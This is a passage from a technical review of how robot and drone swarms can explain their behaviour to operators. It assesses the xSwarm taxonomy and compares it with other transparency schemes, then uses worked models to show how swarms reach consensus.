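- Consensus: some drones classified a shape as a person and others did not. The analyst should look at the images.
- Path planning: the drones flew around a collapsed building and never saw the yard behind it. The operator can send some of them back.
- Communication: one drone detected the person but could not pass the report on. The operator can move the drones closer together.
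- Scheduling: the street was assigned to another group of drones, which has not arrived yet. The operator can wait, or send a closer group.
- Hardware: the person was beyond the range of the camera. A lower flight may be enough.
- Architecture and design: the developers never trained the swarm on flooded streets. People should search the area themselves.

A developer can use the taxonomy as a checklist even without the counts. For example, a display that can explain routes but has no record of which robots agreed won't cover some of the questions that experts ask.

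Communication and hardware together made up 35 of the experts' 100 explanations but only 11 of their 57 questions, or about 19%. Consensus accounted for 24% of the explanations and 32% of the questions. One possible reason is that experts readily suspect a weak radio link or a poor sensor and can check it with one question, while they need several to understand disagreement among many robots. The survey did not test this. Naiseh and colleagues stress that the experts wanted to know not only why the swarm had made a decision but also which robots had contributed to it, and how many.

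The experts raised three challenges in the last part of the questionnaire. Producing explanations can reduce the swarm's performance at its main task. The problem also grows with the number of robots. Finally, an explanation may lack soundness, meaning it may not truthfully reflect the swarm's state and workings.

### Architecture and design

The architecture and design category covers facts about a swarm settled before take-off, such as the number of robots, how many neighbours each can communicate with, how the developers trained the controller, and the rule by which a robot changes tasks. Most explanations in this category cover the whole system rather than a single decision. For example, the answer to "How did the developers choose the swarm's size?" is the same whether or not anything has gone wrong.

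An operator can still use the answer. Suppose the drones have to search 300 hectares and each can cover 15 on one battery charge. Twenty drones are enough, and the developers send 25 to allow for failures. An operator who knows this can tell that losing three drones is not an emergency. If eight are lost, the remaining 17 can cover only 255 hectares, and the operator has to decide which 45 hectares to leave until later.

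Another of the experts' questions was "What is the response threshold function?" Many swarms use such a function to decide when a robot should take up a task. The robot compares the need for the task, called the stimulus, with a threshold of its own. In a common version, the probability that the robot takes up the task is

P = s² / (s² + θ²)

where s is the stimulus and θ is the threshold. Suppose drones can leave the search to relay messages, s is the number of drones that have lost contact, and θ is 5. When two drones have lost contact, each searching drone has a probability of 4/29, or about 14%, of becoming a relay at its next decision. With five out of contact the probability is 50%, and with ten it is 80%. To an operator who doesn't know the rule, a swarm that hardly reacts to two lost drones may look broken. One who does know it can see that the swarm is working as designed, and can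 ask the engineers to lower the threshold if contact matters more on this mission. With θ at 2, two lost drones would be enough for a probability of 50%.

Operators can mistake some design limits for faults. One expert explained that each robot can have only a limited number of communication links. If a drone can maintain links with only four neighbours, a report may have to pass through several drones before it reaches the operator, even when every radio works. Moving the drones closer together can fix a weak signal, but each drone will still be limited to four links.

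The best time to explain such things is usually before a mission, during training. The facts won't change during the flight, and a formula or a limit on links takes longer to understand than an operator can spare during a rescue. An instructor could run a simulation in which two drones lose contact, then one in which ten do, and ask trainees to predict how many others will become relays. Then, during the mission, a short message that the threshold has not been reached would be enough.

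Operator training can't replace every explanation of this kind, because design choices can also cause particular failures. For example, "The swarm has not had enough training in this environment" could explain why the drones missed a casualty. The operator needs to know this during the search, and the developers need to know it afterwards because only they can retrain the controller. The category combines general knowledge of how the swarm works with causes of particular failures. These need to be delivered differently, so a developer who adopts the taxonomy may want to separate them.

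A broader classification, *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), has a similar category among its six main ones. This category covers fixed features of the design, such as sensor accuracy, but also the human's authority to override the robots. In a swarm, that would include who may stop the robots and what each robot does when it receives the order. None of the published examples in the xSwarm category mentions this, although an operator should learn it before a mission.

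### How much weight the counts can carry

The counts record how often experts mentioned each kind of explanation. Nobody in the survey used an explanation to supervise a swarm or rated how useful one would be. Experts may have mentioned consensus often because explaining it helps in many situations, or because it is a familiar research topic. A rarely mentioned cause can still matter most in a particular emergency.

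The counts also don't show how many experts named each category. The 26 respondents gave 100 explanations, almost four each, and the same person could mention consensus more than once, so the 24 mentions of it may have come from fewer than 24 experts.

Small differences between the counts could easily be chance. Even if every mention were independent, the difference between counts of about 24 and 22 would have a standard error of nearly 7. The gap between consensus and scheduling, 24 against 14, is only about 1.6 standard errors. The real uncertainty is greater, because several mentions may come from one person. Only architecture and design has a count that clearly differs from most of the others. The order of the other five could well change in a second survey.

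The choice of incidents also affected the answers. A swarm that stops on its way somewhere prompts explanations about routes, and experts suggested that it was charging its batteries or avoiding obstacles. A missed casualty prompts explanations about sensors and disagreement over what the drones saw. The published counts combine the two incidents, so they don't show how much each one contributed. If the researchers had described a swarm that split in two or crowded over a single street, the totals might have been quite different.

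Clark and colleagues, who created the hurricane case, had already asked how a display should show the number of robots that agree or disagree about an object. The three xSwarm researchers were part of that team, so they were thinking about agreement before the survey began. This is a reason for other researchers to repeat the sorting, though it doesn't make the consensus category wrong.

### Could another person reproduce the sorting?

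One researcher sorted the answers, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have chosen the same category for a statement. The published examples suggest that some categories are hard to separate. An explanation about limited communication between robots is under "communication", a question about the bandwidth between robots is under "hardware", and an explanation about the limited number of links per robot is under "architecture and design". These can all be reasonable choices, but a second person might easily have sorted the statements differently, which would change the counts.

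Researchers can differ widely in how they sort the same interview statements. For *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, Parnell, Fischer and colleagues interviewed six drone operators about trust and sorted their statements into 29 themes. Two human-factors specialists then independently sorted about a tenth of the material. They initially agreed with the original researcher on only 42% and 40% of it, rising to 72% and 65% after they discussed their reasons. Six categories should be easier to apply consistently than 29, so these figures can't be transferred directly to the xSwarm survey. But they show that team discussion, which Naiseh and colleagues also used, can hide a lot of initial disagreement.

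### Experts and operators

The respondents took part as swarm experts, not as people who supervise swarms. An engineer who asks for the response threshold function may want to repair the program, while an operator may only need to know whether to wait. Professional drone operators and designers shaped the hurricane case in the earlier workshop, but the survey was not aimed at them. In the job they designed, the operator watches batteries, radio links and structural damage, which all fall under hardware or communication.

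*Avoiding automation surprise* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison. It draws on interviews with nine working pilots of medium and large drones, who averaged 527 flying hours on such aircraft. Each pilot described one real event in which they had decided to intervene in an automated flight and one in which the system had intervened or signalled that the crew should, giving 18 events in total.

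Under the xSwarm categories, about eleven of these events are hardware problems, such as failed air-data sensors, generators and engines. One is a lost communications link. Four involve avoiding bad weather or other aircraft, which fits path planning best. The other two are mistakes in what a user entered, which have no obvious place in the taxonomy. None involves consensus or scheduling.

The comparison casts doubt on hardware's low rank in the survey as a guide to operators' needs. Hardware came fourth among the experts' explanations and last among their questions, but it accounted for more than half of the pilots' events. In three of these events, the pilot noticed a developing fault before the system reported it. The comparison can't show that swarm operators don't need explanations of consensus, because each pilot flew a single aircraft that had no other robots to agree with.

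The pilots also talked more about the indications on their displays than about any other theme. This suggests that the way a fault appears on the screen may cause operators as much difficulty as the type of fault. The xSwarm categories describe only what an explanation is about, so they can't help a designer decide how to present it.

Naiseh and colleagues call their taxonomy preliminary and their survey an early investigation to prepare for more detailed ones. They used a concrete scenario because they expected few people in industry to have a settled idea of what an explainable swarm would be. They offer the categories as a guide for developers gathering requirements, which is a reasonable use, but the evidence doesn't support using the counts to rank what operators need.

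### What the categories leave out

The most surprising omission from the six categories is emergence. Naiseh and colleagues argue in their introduction that explaining a swarm requires explaining group behaviour that may not be the sum of what the individual robots do. Consensus comes closest to covering this, since agreement is a property of the group, but a swarm can circle, bunch up or split without choosing between options.

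The robots that form a circle do so because each one keeps the robot ahead at the edge of its view. This steering rule fits the architecture and design category, but the taxonomy has no category for explaining how the rule leads to a circle, which is the part that puzzles the operator. This may be partly because neither incident shown to the experts included a pattern that called for such an explanation. Later studies have tried to provide one, including *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026), which links what single robots observe to the patterns their group forms. Hauert (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications*, still lists transparent emergent behaviour among the things that engineers have to develop.

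The taxonomy also has no clear place for explanations of how a robot's software interprets an image. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, gives the example of a display that marks a casualty as "prioritised due to 85% thermal match and motion anomaly". The sensor may be working well and the robots may all agree, so this reason fits neither the hardware nor the consensus category. An analyst who has to decide whether a warm shape is a person or a car engine especially needs this kind of explanation.

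Explanations that refer to people's instructions are missing too. The two input errors in the pilots' accounts fall into this category. In the hurricane case, the drones might stop because they had reached the edge of the airspace the operator assigned an hour earlier, or patrol in circles because the operator had chosen this as the response to lost contact. The most helpful explanation would then be a reminder of the instruction.

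Path planning and scheduling, however, don't fit swarms well in the narrow sense that Naiseh and colleagues use. Some experts explained the stop by an "initial plan" and asked why a group had a certain task, as if a planner had assigned it. They may have imagined a hybrid of central planning and local control. Such hybrids are common enough in practice that these questions are worth answering.

### How researchers have used the taxonomy

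The same research group has built on the survey. Soorati, Naiseh and colleagues describe a simulation platform for disaster management in *Enabling trustworthiness in human-swarm systems through a digital twin*. They drew its requirements from the expert survey and from interviews with experienced drone operators, and report that the platform can meet them. Developers can therefore turn the categories into a specification, but this work doesn't show that the specification is right. A follow-on project, the University of Southampton's *XHS*, aims to let a system judge how critical a situation is and then decide what to display, how, when and why. *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) reports a user study by members of the group on forecasts of a swarm's behaviour. None of this work tests whether the six categories are complete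 or whether operators benefit from all of them, and no other group appears to have done so.

*HEXAR* (2026) describes a system for single robots in which separate programs, called component explainers, each explain one part of the robot, such as navigation or task planning. When a user asks a question, a selector chooses the relevant explainers and combines their answers. A similar system for swarms could have one explainer for each xSwarm category. If the operator asked why the drones had stopped, the selector might call on the path planning explainer first and the hardware explainer second. The overlaps between categories would then become a practical problem, because a question about a weak connection could go to three explainers. Each explainer would also have to collect data from many robots instead of one.

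The taxonomy itself could be tested the way Mavridou and colleagues tested theirs. They built their categories from 361 requirements that two researchers had independently picked out of 14 sources, with 87% initial agreement. Five specialists then assessed whether the categories were clear. Finally, the team tried to sort 448 new requirements from 19 other sources into the categories, and 412 of them (92%) fit.

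A similar test of the xSwarm taxonomy could start with records of real swarm incidents and the questions operators asked at the time. Two people would independently sort the questions into the taxonomy's categories, and any questions that didn't fit would show which categories were missing. This would test how well the categories cover operators' questions, but testing whether the answers help would still require experiments in which operators use them to supervise a swarm.

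## Other ways to classify explanations for groups of robots

The xSwarm taxonomy sorts explanations by topic, such as consensus or hardware. Other researchers have sorted them by what the operator learns, by the steps that turn a robot's data into words, or by the question a person asks. Another approach lists the conditions that make a swarm easy or hard for an operator to follow.

### State, reasons and forecast

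Many roboticists use a model called situation awareness-based agent transparency, or SAT, which dates from 2014. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe its three levels of information that a machine should give its operator:

- Level 1 is the machine's current state, goals and plans.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
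- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is.

The SAT levels correspond to perception, understanding and projection in situation awareness. A person builds situation awareness in that order, but a display can provide information at any level without the others. For example, a screen could show a forecast that the drones will move again in four minutes without explaining why they stopped.

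Chen and colleagues report an experiment with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while monitoring the robot on a display. Each person used four versions of the display, which showed level 1, levels 1 and 2, all three levels, and all three levels plus uncertainty. With all three levels, participants understood the robot's reasoning better, predicted its future state better, and trusted it more than with only levels 1 and 2. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload did not differ between versions. The effects were modest. The display version accounted for about 6% of the variation in comprehension and 10% of the variation in trust.

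Surprisingly, comprehension improved when the display added forecasts, which belong to level 3. Seeing where the robot was predicted to end up may have helped people work out why it acted as it did. Designers can use the levels as a checklist, but they shouldn't assume that each level improves only the matching kind of awareness.

The supply robot was one machine with one list of priorities, but for a swarm, an engineer has to write software that combines the drones' separate reports into an account of the group. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes circular displays that applied the model to swarms. The displays showed which directions robots had taken from their base (level 1). They also stretched towards the direction with the most support among the robots, to forecast where the group would go (level 3). The description includes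 no example of level 2, which is the hardest level to supply when the reasons are spread across many robots.

### From a robot's forces to the operator's language

Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, say that researchers use "transparency" widely but define it poorly. In their architecture, HST3, transparency is the overarching concept, comprising interpretability, explainability and predictability. Transparency supports the operator's situation awareness, which in turn supports trust. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) cites the group's work as an example of a framework that builds on SAT.

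*JSwarm* (2022), a later paper from the same research group, sets out formal definitions of these terms. In plain words, they are:

- Interpretability means translating a statement from one language into another, such as from a robot's internal numbers into English.
- Explainability means giving the reasons why a robot chose a goal, behaviour or action at a particular time.
- Predictability means working out new facts from known ones, so that teammates are ready for what the robot does next.
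- Transparency means deciding how much of the other three to show a teammate, and in what language.

*JSwarm* traces the flow of information through the example of a robot "sheepdog" that herds a swarm of "sheep":

1. The sheepdog senses its own position and the positions of the sheep and the paddock.
2. It receives a goal from a person or sets one itself.
3. It chooses a behaviour. If all the sheep are within a set distance of the herd's centre, it drives the herd towards the paddock. Otherwise it goes to collect the sheep farthest from the centre.
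4. A planner turns this behaviour into a series of velocities, which the researchers call force vectors.
5. An explanation and prediction module produces the reasons for the movement and a forecast of what comes next, still in the form of vectors.
6. An interpreter translates the vectors into short sentences for the human teammate, such as "COME to Collection Point".

The translation also works in reverse, turning the person's sentences into vectors that the robot can act on. The language takes its structure from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language with only three main verbs. Attraction to a place becomes "COME", repulsion becomes "GO" and staying put becomes "DO".

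The paper also shows how timing limits explanation. In one example, the controller acts once a second, the planner makes a plan every 5 seconds and the robot explains itself every 20 seconds, so each explanation has to cover 20 control steps and four plans. If a sentence took 25 seconds to produce, the robot would fall behind and have to choose which actions to explain. The problem is worse for a swarm, because 20 drones each explaining themselves every 20 seconds would send the operator one sentence per second.

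HST3 and its related definitions highlight translation, a step that SAT assumes. *JSwarm* requires a translation to neither add nor lose meaning, which is one part of soundness. However, the sheepdog guides the swarm from outside and, in the example, has complete and accurate knowledge of every sheep. No drone in the hurricane search would have such knowledge of its group. The example also shows only how one robot explains its own choices, not how to combine the reasons of many robots.

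### Conditions that help or hinder an operator

*Transparency* (Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams, 2019) draws on research on other human-machine systems to collect factors that affect transparency or are affected by it, then examines the difficulties that swarms would add. Radio bandwidth is limited in practice, though earlier studies of swarm transparency had assumed perfect communication. People also can't follow a large number of robots, and emergent behaviour changes with the environment.

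*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) uses part of the resulting map. Seven factors connect directly to transparency: explainability, usability, performance, information, understanding, whether the operator can perceive what the system is doing, and whether the operator can direct it. Other factors, including timing, reliability, workload and situation awareness, act less directly. Explainability, usability and performance have the most links to other factors on the map, but the number of links doesn't measure how strong a factor's effects are.

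This is a list of things for a designer to check, and explanation is only one of them. A true explanation can still fail if it arrives too late or if the operator has no command that would deal with the problem, and rewriting it won't help in either case.

Performance is an awkward item on the list because, if good results count as evidence of transparency, a capable swarm may seem transparent even when its operator understands very little. Measuring comprehension separately, as both 2020 studies did, helps avoid this mistake.

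In these studies, one operator helped four groups of 200 simulated drones choose the best of several targets. In the display study, an abstract picture of each group provided better transparency overall than a map showing every drone. In the other study, which also varied the algorithm the drones used to choose, no single combination of algorithm and display was best. Transparency covers so many factors that different designs can easily score best on different measures.

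### Questions about shared routes

*Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* (Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) bases its taxonomy on the questions people ask about software that calculates collision-free routes for many robots at once. One planner often does this for the whole group, so the taxonomy fits centrally planned teams better than swarms, although it also covers some decentralised methods.

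The researchers first interviewed four experts for about an hour each. Three held senior industry roles, and one was a professor with strong industry links. Two worked on warehouses, one on mining, construction and transport, and one on computer games. The researchers used the transcripts to draft a list of questions and explanations.

Ten experts then filled in a questionnaire. They explained three animated examples in their own words, criticised explanations modelled on the output of simple prototype programs, and suggested changes to the draft. The researchers stopped recruiting when the answers no longer produced new kinds of questions or explanations.

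The final taxonomy has five kinds of question:

| Subject of the question | Example |
|---|---|
| Plan | Why did these robots stop here? |
| Metric, the quantity the planner tries to improve | Why is this plan not the best possible? |
| Consistency | Why is there always congestion in this area? |
| Algorithm | Why does the algorithm take so long to find a path? |
| Design | Why do I need this many robots? |

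Of the 23 sample questions, 13 are about the plan. The researchers reworded other kinds of question as "why" questions. For example, "What should I change to get this behaviour?" became "Why did I not get this behaviour?", and the answer would be that it required a certain change. This keeps the list consistent but hides a difference that matters to operators, who may want to know what to do more than why something happened.

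The taxonomy sorts explanations separately from questions, into four categories:

- Plan-based explanations describe how robots affect each other, such as one robot's delay holding up the next.
- Problem-based explanations refer to what the planner had to work with, including the map, the number of robots and their priorities.
- Algorithm-based explanations refer to the planner's methods, settings, information or bugs.
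- Execution-based explanations refer to what happened when the robots carried out the plan, such as a breakdown.

The problem-based and algorithm-based categories contain 36 of the 44 sample explanations, while the execution category contains only two. The low count for execution may reflect the participants' work on planning software, since hardware faults were common in the incidents that drone pilots described in Grindley and colleagues' study.

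Several participants said that bad group behaviour often begins with a "core event", such as one robot blocking a path and delaying many others. Explaining that event would be more useful than listing all the delays. This fits swarms well, since a disturbance can spread from neighbour to neighbour. The taxonomy also includes another relevant possibility, that a robot in a decentralised system had wrong or insufficient information.

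Brandao and colleagues asked experts to correct their draft categories, a check the xSwarm survey lacked. But their sample was small, and they began recruiting among their own contacts. They recommend further studies with the people who would use the explanations, such as warehouse engineers. One interviewee doubted that explanation was the most urgent need where people work beside robots, and thought it might matter more that robots move as people expect, so that people don't need to ask for explanations.

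### Comparing the schemes

*Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, a recent paper by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, reviews earlier literature on systems in which many people or machines interact. It suggests describing and comparing explanations by the observer's viewpoint, the mechanism described, the time covered, and the individuals or groups involved.

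The table compares this proposal with the other schemes.

| Scheme | Subject matter | Form of question | Level | Time | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xSwarm, Naiseh and colleagues | Six topics, from consensus to design | Mostly why, how and how many | Robots, subgroups and the swarm | Mostly past and present | Operators and developers |
| SAT, Chen and colleagues | State, reasoning and forecast | What, why and what next | One machine, or a program that manages several | Present and future | Operator |
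| HST3, Hepworth and colleagues | Translation, reasons and prediction | Why this action, and what next | Mainly the robot that communicates | Present and future | Human or machine teammate |
| Transparency factors, Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams | Conditions for transparency | No set form | Operator and swarm together | No set time | Operator, with the list itself meant for designers |
| Route taxonomy, Brandao and colleagues | Plan, problem, algorithm and execution | Why, and why not | One robot, several or the whole plan | Current plans and repeated patterns | Developers, site engineers, layout designers and managers |
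| Four dimensions, Woodgate and colleagues | Access to information, understanding and reasons | How, what, where and why | Individuals, groups or the system | Past, present and future | Users, affected people, regulators, builders and other machines |

The schemes divide explanations in different ways, so a designer can combine them. Crossing the six xSwarm topics with the three SAT levels gives 18 types of information. For hardware, level 1 might cover a drone's battery charge, level 2 might cover why it landed (the charge was low), and level 3 might cover when it will be ready to fly. The xSwarm taxonomy has no separate place for that forecast, and a designer using only SAT might forget to cover hardware.

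### One stopped swarm under each scheme

Suppose 20 drones are flying to the search area when drone 7 loses its satellite-navigation signal and hovers until the signal returns. Each drone must stay within 30 metres of its neighbours in the formation. Drone 7's neighbours therefore stop, then their neighbours do, and within a minute all 20 are hovering.

Under xSwarm, the lost signal counts as a hardware explanation and the 30-metre rule as an architecture and design explanation. The operator needs both, because the lost signal explains why one drone stopped and the rule explains why the other 19 did. A designer can use the categories to decide which topics to cover, but they do not connect the two causes or show the operator how long the stop will last.

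A display based on SAT would show that the drones are hovering and that their goal is still the search area (level 1). It would give the lost signal and the rule as reasons (level 2), then estimate when the drones will move again and show how uncertain that estimate is (level 3). This is close to what an operator needs to decide whether to wait. However, drone 15, at the far end of the group, may have detected only that its neighbour stopped. SAT does not specify how to trace the cause back through the other drones to drone 7.

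HST3 would divide the task into giving reasons, making a forecast and translating both. The language in *JSwarm* shows how the translation can lose meaning. All 20 drones have a velocity of zero, which could be translated as "DO nothing". This is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish the drone with a fault from the drones obeying a rule. The designer would have to add words for waiting and for a lost signal.

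The transparency factors raise practical points about the stop, though they don't explain it. An operator needs to notice that drone 7 stopped first, receive the reason in time and have a way to act on it. Even an excellent explanation won't get the other 19 drones moving if the software has no command that lets them leave drone 7 behind.

In the route taxonomy, "Why did these drones stop here?" is a question about the plan. The best answer combines an execution-based explanation (the technical failure of drone 7) with a plan-based one (the chain of delays that followed). This taxonomy is the clearest about how the stop spread. If the drones stop at the same place on every flight, the operator can ask a consistency question instead, and may discover that a tall building blocks the signal. But the taxonomy has no category for forecasts. Also, an explanation that another route would be worse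 makes no sense if the drones never compared routes.

Woodgate and colleagues' dimensions would separate the operator's account from the engineer's. The operator needs to know about the present and the next few minutes, while the engineer also needs the history of drone 7's signal. The paper also distinguishes groups whose members act individually, which can be explained by a history of causes, from groups that act on a shared intention, which can be explained by that intention. A swarm fits neither class neatly because its drones coordinate without forming a joint intention. A history of causes is safer because an operator who hears that the swarm "wants to stay together" might expect the drones to wait for any lost member, even one outside the formation that the rule does not cover.

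### Where the definitions conflict

Transparency has the most definitions. In their display study, Roundtree and colleagues found that other authors had defined it as a communication, process, method, mechanism, property, emergent characteristic, explanation or quality of an interface. They call it a principle. Some of these differences are only in wording, but others would change what a designer builds.

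A screen that lists every message the 20 drones have sent makes those messages transparent to the operator under Woodgate and colleagues' definition, because the information is available even if the operator can't make sense of it. The screen doesn't meet Hepworth and colleagues' definition, because it offers no translation, reasons or predictions. Longo also links transparency to meaningful human understanding, but warns that "raw transparency" can overwhelm people and says an explanation should be selective and suited to the recipient's role.

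Researchers also differ on how explanation relates to transparency. Hepworth and colleagues treat explanation as part of transparency, while Roundtree and colleagues treat it as a factor that affects transparency. Woodgate and colleagues treat it as a separate activity that can make a system more transparent or easier to understand.

Definitions of interpretability also differ. *JSwarm* defines it as a translation from one language to another. Woodgate and colleagues define it as a relation between a system and a particular observer, so the same sentence may be interpretable to an engineer but not to a firefighter. A designer who uses the first definition might test only whether the translation is correct, while one who uses the second would also have to test it on firefighters.

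A requirement that "the swarm must be transparent" is therefore too vague for a contract or a specification. A better requirement would list what the operator must be able to find out, such as which drone stopped first and when the group will move again. Woodgate and colleagues suggest counting an explanation as useful if it is truthful and the recipient draws better conclusions with it than from their observations alone. To test this for the stopped swarm, researchers could show two groups of operators the same recording, give only one group the explanation, and ask both to name the drone that caused the stop.

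### Have the schemes helped designers?

None of the schemes appears to have been tested by comparing designers who used it with designers who did not. SAT has the best evidence, because people have used displays based on it and benefited from the added information. However, the experiment with the supply robot did not test whether SAT helps designers, who might have chosen the same information without it. The experiment also involved only one robot, so its results may not carry over to a swarm.

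Roundtree and colleagues chose their measures from the transparency factors. This shows that researchers can use the list to evaluate a display, but not that the list leads to a better display. Brandao and colleagues' ten questionnaire respondents improved the content of the route taxonomy, but they did not use it to design a system. Many of them expected explanations to help with developing and debugging algorithms. The schemes of Hepworth and colleagues and of Woodgate and colleagues come from existing definitions and literature.

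Brandao and colleagues expect that a good explanation system will take several rounds of technical development and evaluation with users.

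## Explaining how a swarm reached a decision

Consensus is agreement among a swarm's robots on one option. Experts in the xSwarm survey raised this topic most often. An operator may want to know why the swarm chose that option, or whether it is about to switch to another.

### How robots choose

A swarm that has to pick the best of a limited number of options faces what researchers call the best-of-n problem, which Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo (2017), in *The best-of-n problem in robot swarms*, define formally. Suppose 50 drones in the hurricane case need a roof to use as a forward base, and some roofs have more clear space than others. No drone inspects every roof or counts everyone's votes. Each one repeats a cycle, which *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?* (2019) describes roughly as follows:

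1. Sample. The drone visits the roof it currently supports and estimates how good it is.
2. Advertise. It broadcasts its choice to nearby drones for a time proportional to its estimate, so a roof that is twice as good gets twice as much airtime.
3. Reconsider. It applies a decision rule to the messages it has recently heard. Under the voter rule, it copies a randomly chosen neighbour. Under the majority rule, it adopts the option that most of its neighbours support.
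4. Repeat. The drone samples again, and the cycle continues until support for one roof reaches a threshold set by the designer.

Another decision rule, cross-inhibition, comes from honeybees choosing a nest. A robot that hears a conflicting opinion becomes undecided, and only undecided robots adopt a neighbour's opinion. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with the voter rule using equations, simulations and 24 experiments with 50 small robots. In one task, the robots moved over a floor of red and blue tiles and had to agree on which colour covered more of it. Single robots made very poor estimates, but the swarm could still choose well because the better option was broadcast more, which amplified small differences in support.

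In the physical experiments, the results differed slightly from the predictions when the swarm was close to full agreement. The researchers think this happened because some robots had become trapped at the edges of the arena. An operator might mistake a few stuck robots for ones that disagree with the rest.

### A majority that is shrinking

A simple model shows why the current level of support can mislead an operator. Let x be the share of drones that support roof A, with the rest supporting roof B, and let qA and qB be the quality of the two roofs. Each drone can hear all the others and reconsiders at an average rate σ by copying one of the messages it hears. Because better roofs get more airtime, the probability that it copies a message for A is

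p = qA·x / (qA·x + qB·(1 − x))

and the share supporting A changes at the rate

dx/dt = σ(p − x)

Here σx is the rate at which supporters of A reconsider, and σp is the rate at which drones finish reconsidering and support A. When p is less than x, A loses support.

Suppose 30 of the 50 drones support roof A, so x = 0.6, but B is twice as good (qA = 1 and qB = 2). Then p = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.43. If each drone reconsiders once a minute on average, A's share initially falls by about 17 percentage points a minute. A loses its majority after about 35 seconds, and its share drops below 10% in just under four and a half minutes. An operator who checked the screen at the start would see 60% support for A, even though A was about to lose.

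Substituting p into the second equation gives

dx/dt = σ·x(1 − x)(qA − qB) / (qA·x + qB·(1 − x))

As long as both roofs have some support, only qA − qB determines whether A gains or loses support. The size of the current majority affects only how long the change takes. If the roofs are equally good, the model predicts no change, and in a real swarm chance would decide. *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (2022) reports that support fluctuates widely under the voter rule when the options are similar in quality, and that the best option may win only a narrow majority.

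The model also predicts that a unanimous swarm will never switch, because no robot is left to advertise the other roof. In the 2022 study, however, swarms that started in full agreement on the worse option still switched to the better one. These swarms included equal numbers of stubborn robots for each option, which would have kept advertising both.

These equations simplify how real swarms behave. Zakir and colleagues found that basic equations of this type matched only the broad behavior of their simulated robots. The equations matched closely once the researchers added separate phases for exploring and advertising.

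### What an agreement percentage leaves out

Swarms with the same 60% support for A can be heading for different outcomes. In each case below, 30 drones support A, 20 support B, and each drone reconsiders once a minute on average.

| Situation | Better roof | Change in A's share |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 drones can hear each other | B, twice as good | Falling by 17 points a minute |
| All 50 drones can hear each other | A, twice as good | Rising by 15 points a minute |
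| A group of 30 supports A and a separate group of 20 supports B, with no contact between them | B, twice as good | None |
| All 50 drones can hear each other, but false messages for A determine 30% of their choices | B, twice as good | None |

Each of the two separate groups is unanimous, so every drone hears only messages that match its own opinion and neither group will switch. Waiting would make sense if the drones were in one mixed group, but it won't help here because the supporters of A can't hear about the better roof until someone restores contact.

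The false messages cause a deadlock in a different way. The chance that a drone supports A after reconsidering is 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3, or about 0.6. A therefore gains supporters as fast as it loses them, and support for the worse roof stays at 60%. Zakir and colleagues found that swarms using the voter rule often deadlock when some of their information is biased. Cross-inhibition led to faster and more cohesive decisions across a wide range of biases.

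In their equations, tampered messages, stubborn robots and robots that sometimes rely on their own sensors instead of their neighbours have equivalent effects on support. This makes a deadlock hard to explain, because an operator who sees only the number of supporters can't tell an attack from a harmless bias in what the robots find.

The percentage of robots in agreement is ambiguous when some are undecided. If 20 drones support A, 15 support B and 15 are undecided, A has the support of 40% of the swarm but 57% of the drones with an opinion. A display could reasonably show either number as "agreement", so the label should make clear which drones it covers.

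A percentage also doesn't show how much evidence supports the choice. Thirty drones may have inspected roof A separately, or two may have inspected it and the others copied them. In the cycle above, drones inspect an option after copying it, but a drone may never visit the alternative. The swarm could agree on A because B is harder to find.

An agreement percentage therefore leaves out direction, fragmentation and evidence. One expert surveyed by Naiseh and colleagues asked about the first two, wanting to know which decisions were emerging, whether one was dominant and by how much, and "how will this opinion evolve". Others asked how many robots had detected the casualties and which of a casualty's features the robots agreed on, which are questions about evidence. A more useful message about the roofs might be: "30 of 50 drones support roof A, down from 38 a minute ago. Twelve drones have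 inspected roof B and rate it twice as high. All drones are in contact." To produce this message, a computer would need the history of support, a map of working links between drones and a record of inspections.

### When the nearest site wins

*Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020) studied what happens when an operator supervises choices of this kind. Four simulated swarms of 200 drones each had to find the best site within 500 metres of their base, move the base there and then choose again. Site values ranged from 0.7 to 1.0, and drones judged them with an error of 10%. Each swarm started with four sites that were 150, 250 or 350 metres away. Decisions were easy when the best site was close to the base and difficult when it was far away.

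Drones exchanged messages only inside the base. No drone had access to the overall level of support, so a drone committed to a site after receiving 15 messages in a row for it from drones in the same state. It then recruited other drones it met. If 90% of the relevant messages favoured one site, 15 in a row would all favour it about 21% of the time. At 60%, this would happen only about once in 2,000 runs. The immediate reason the swarm decided when it did is therefore that some drones happened to receive such a run. Most operators would find it more useful to know that support had become strong enough to make these runs likely.

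The researchers compared three decision models:

- The original model (M1) follows the honeybees. Supporters of a site recruit undecided drones and discourage supporters of other sites, and they have more influence if the site is valuable and has many supporters.
- The corrected model (M2) adds two mechanisms to offset the advantage of nearby sites. Supporters of nearby sites wait longer before they take full part in the discussion, and supporters of distant sites try to influence others more often.
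- In the operator-led model (M3), drones find and assess sites but do not persuade each other. The operator has to build support for a site and make the decision.

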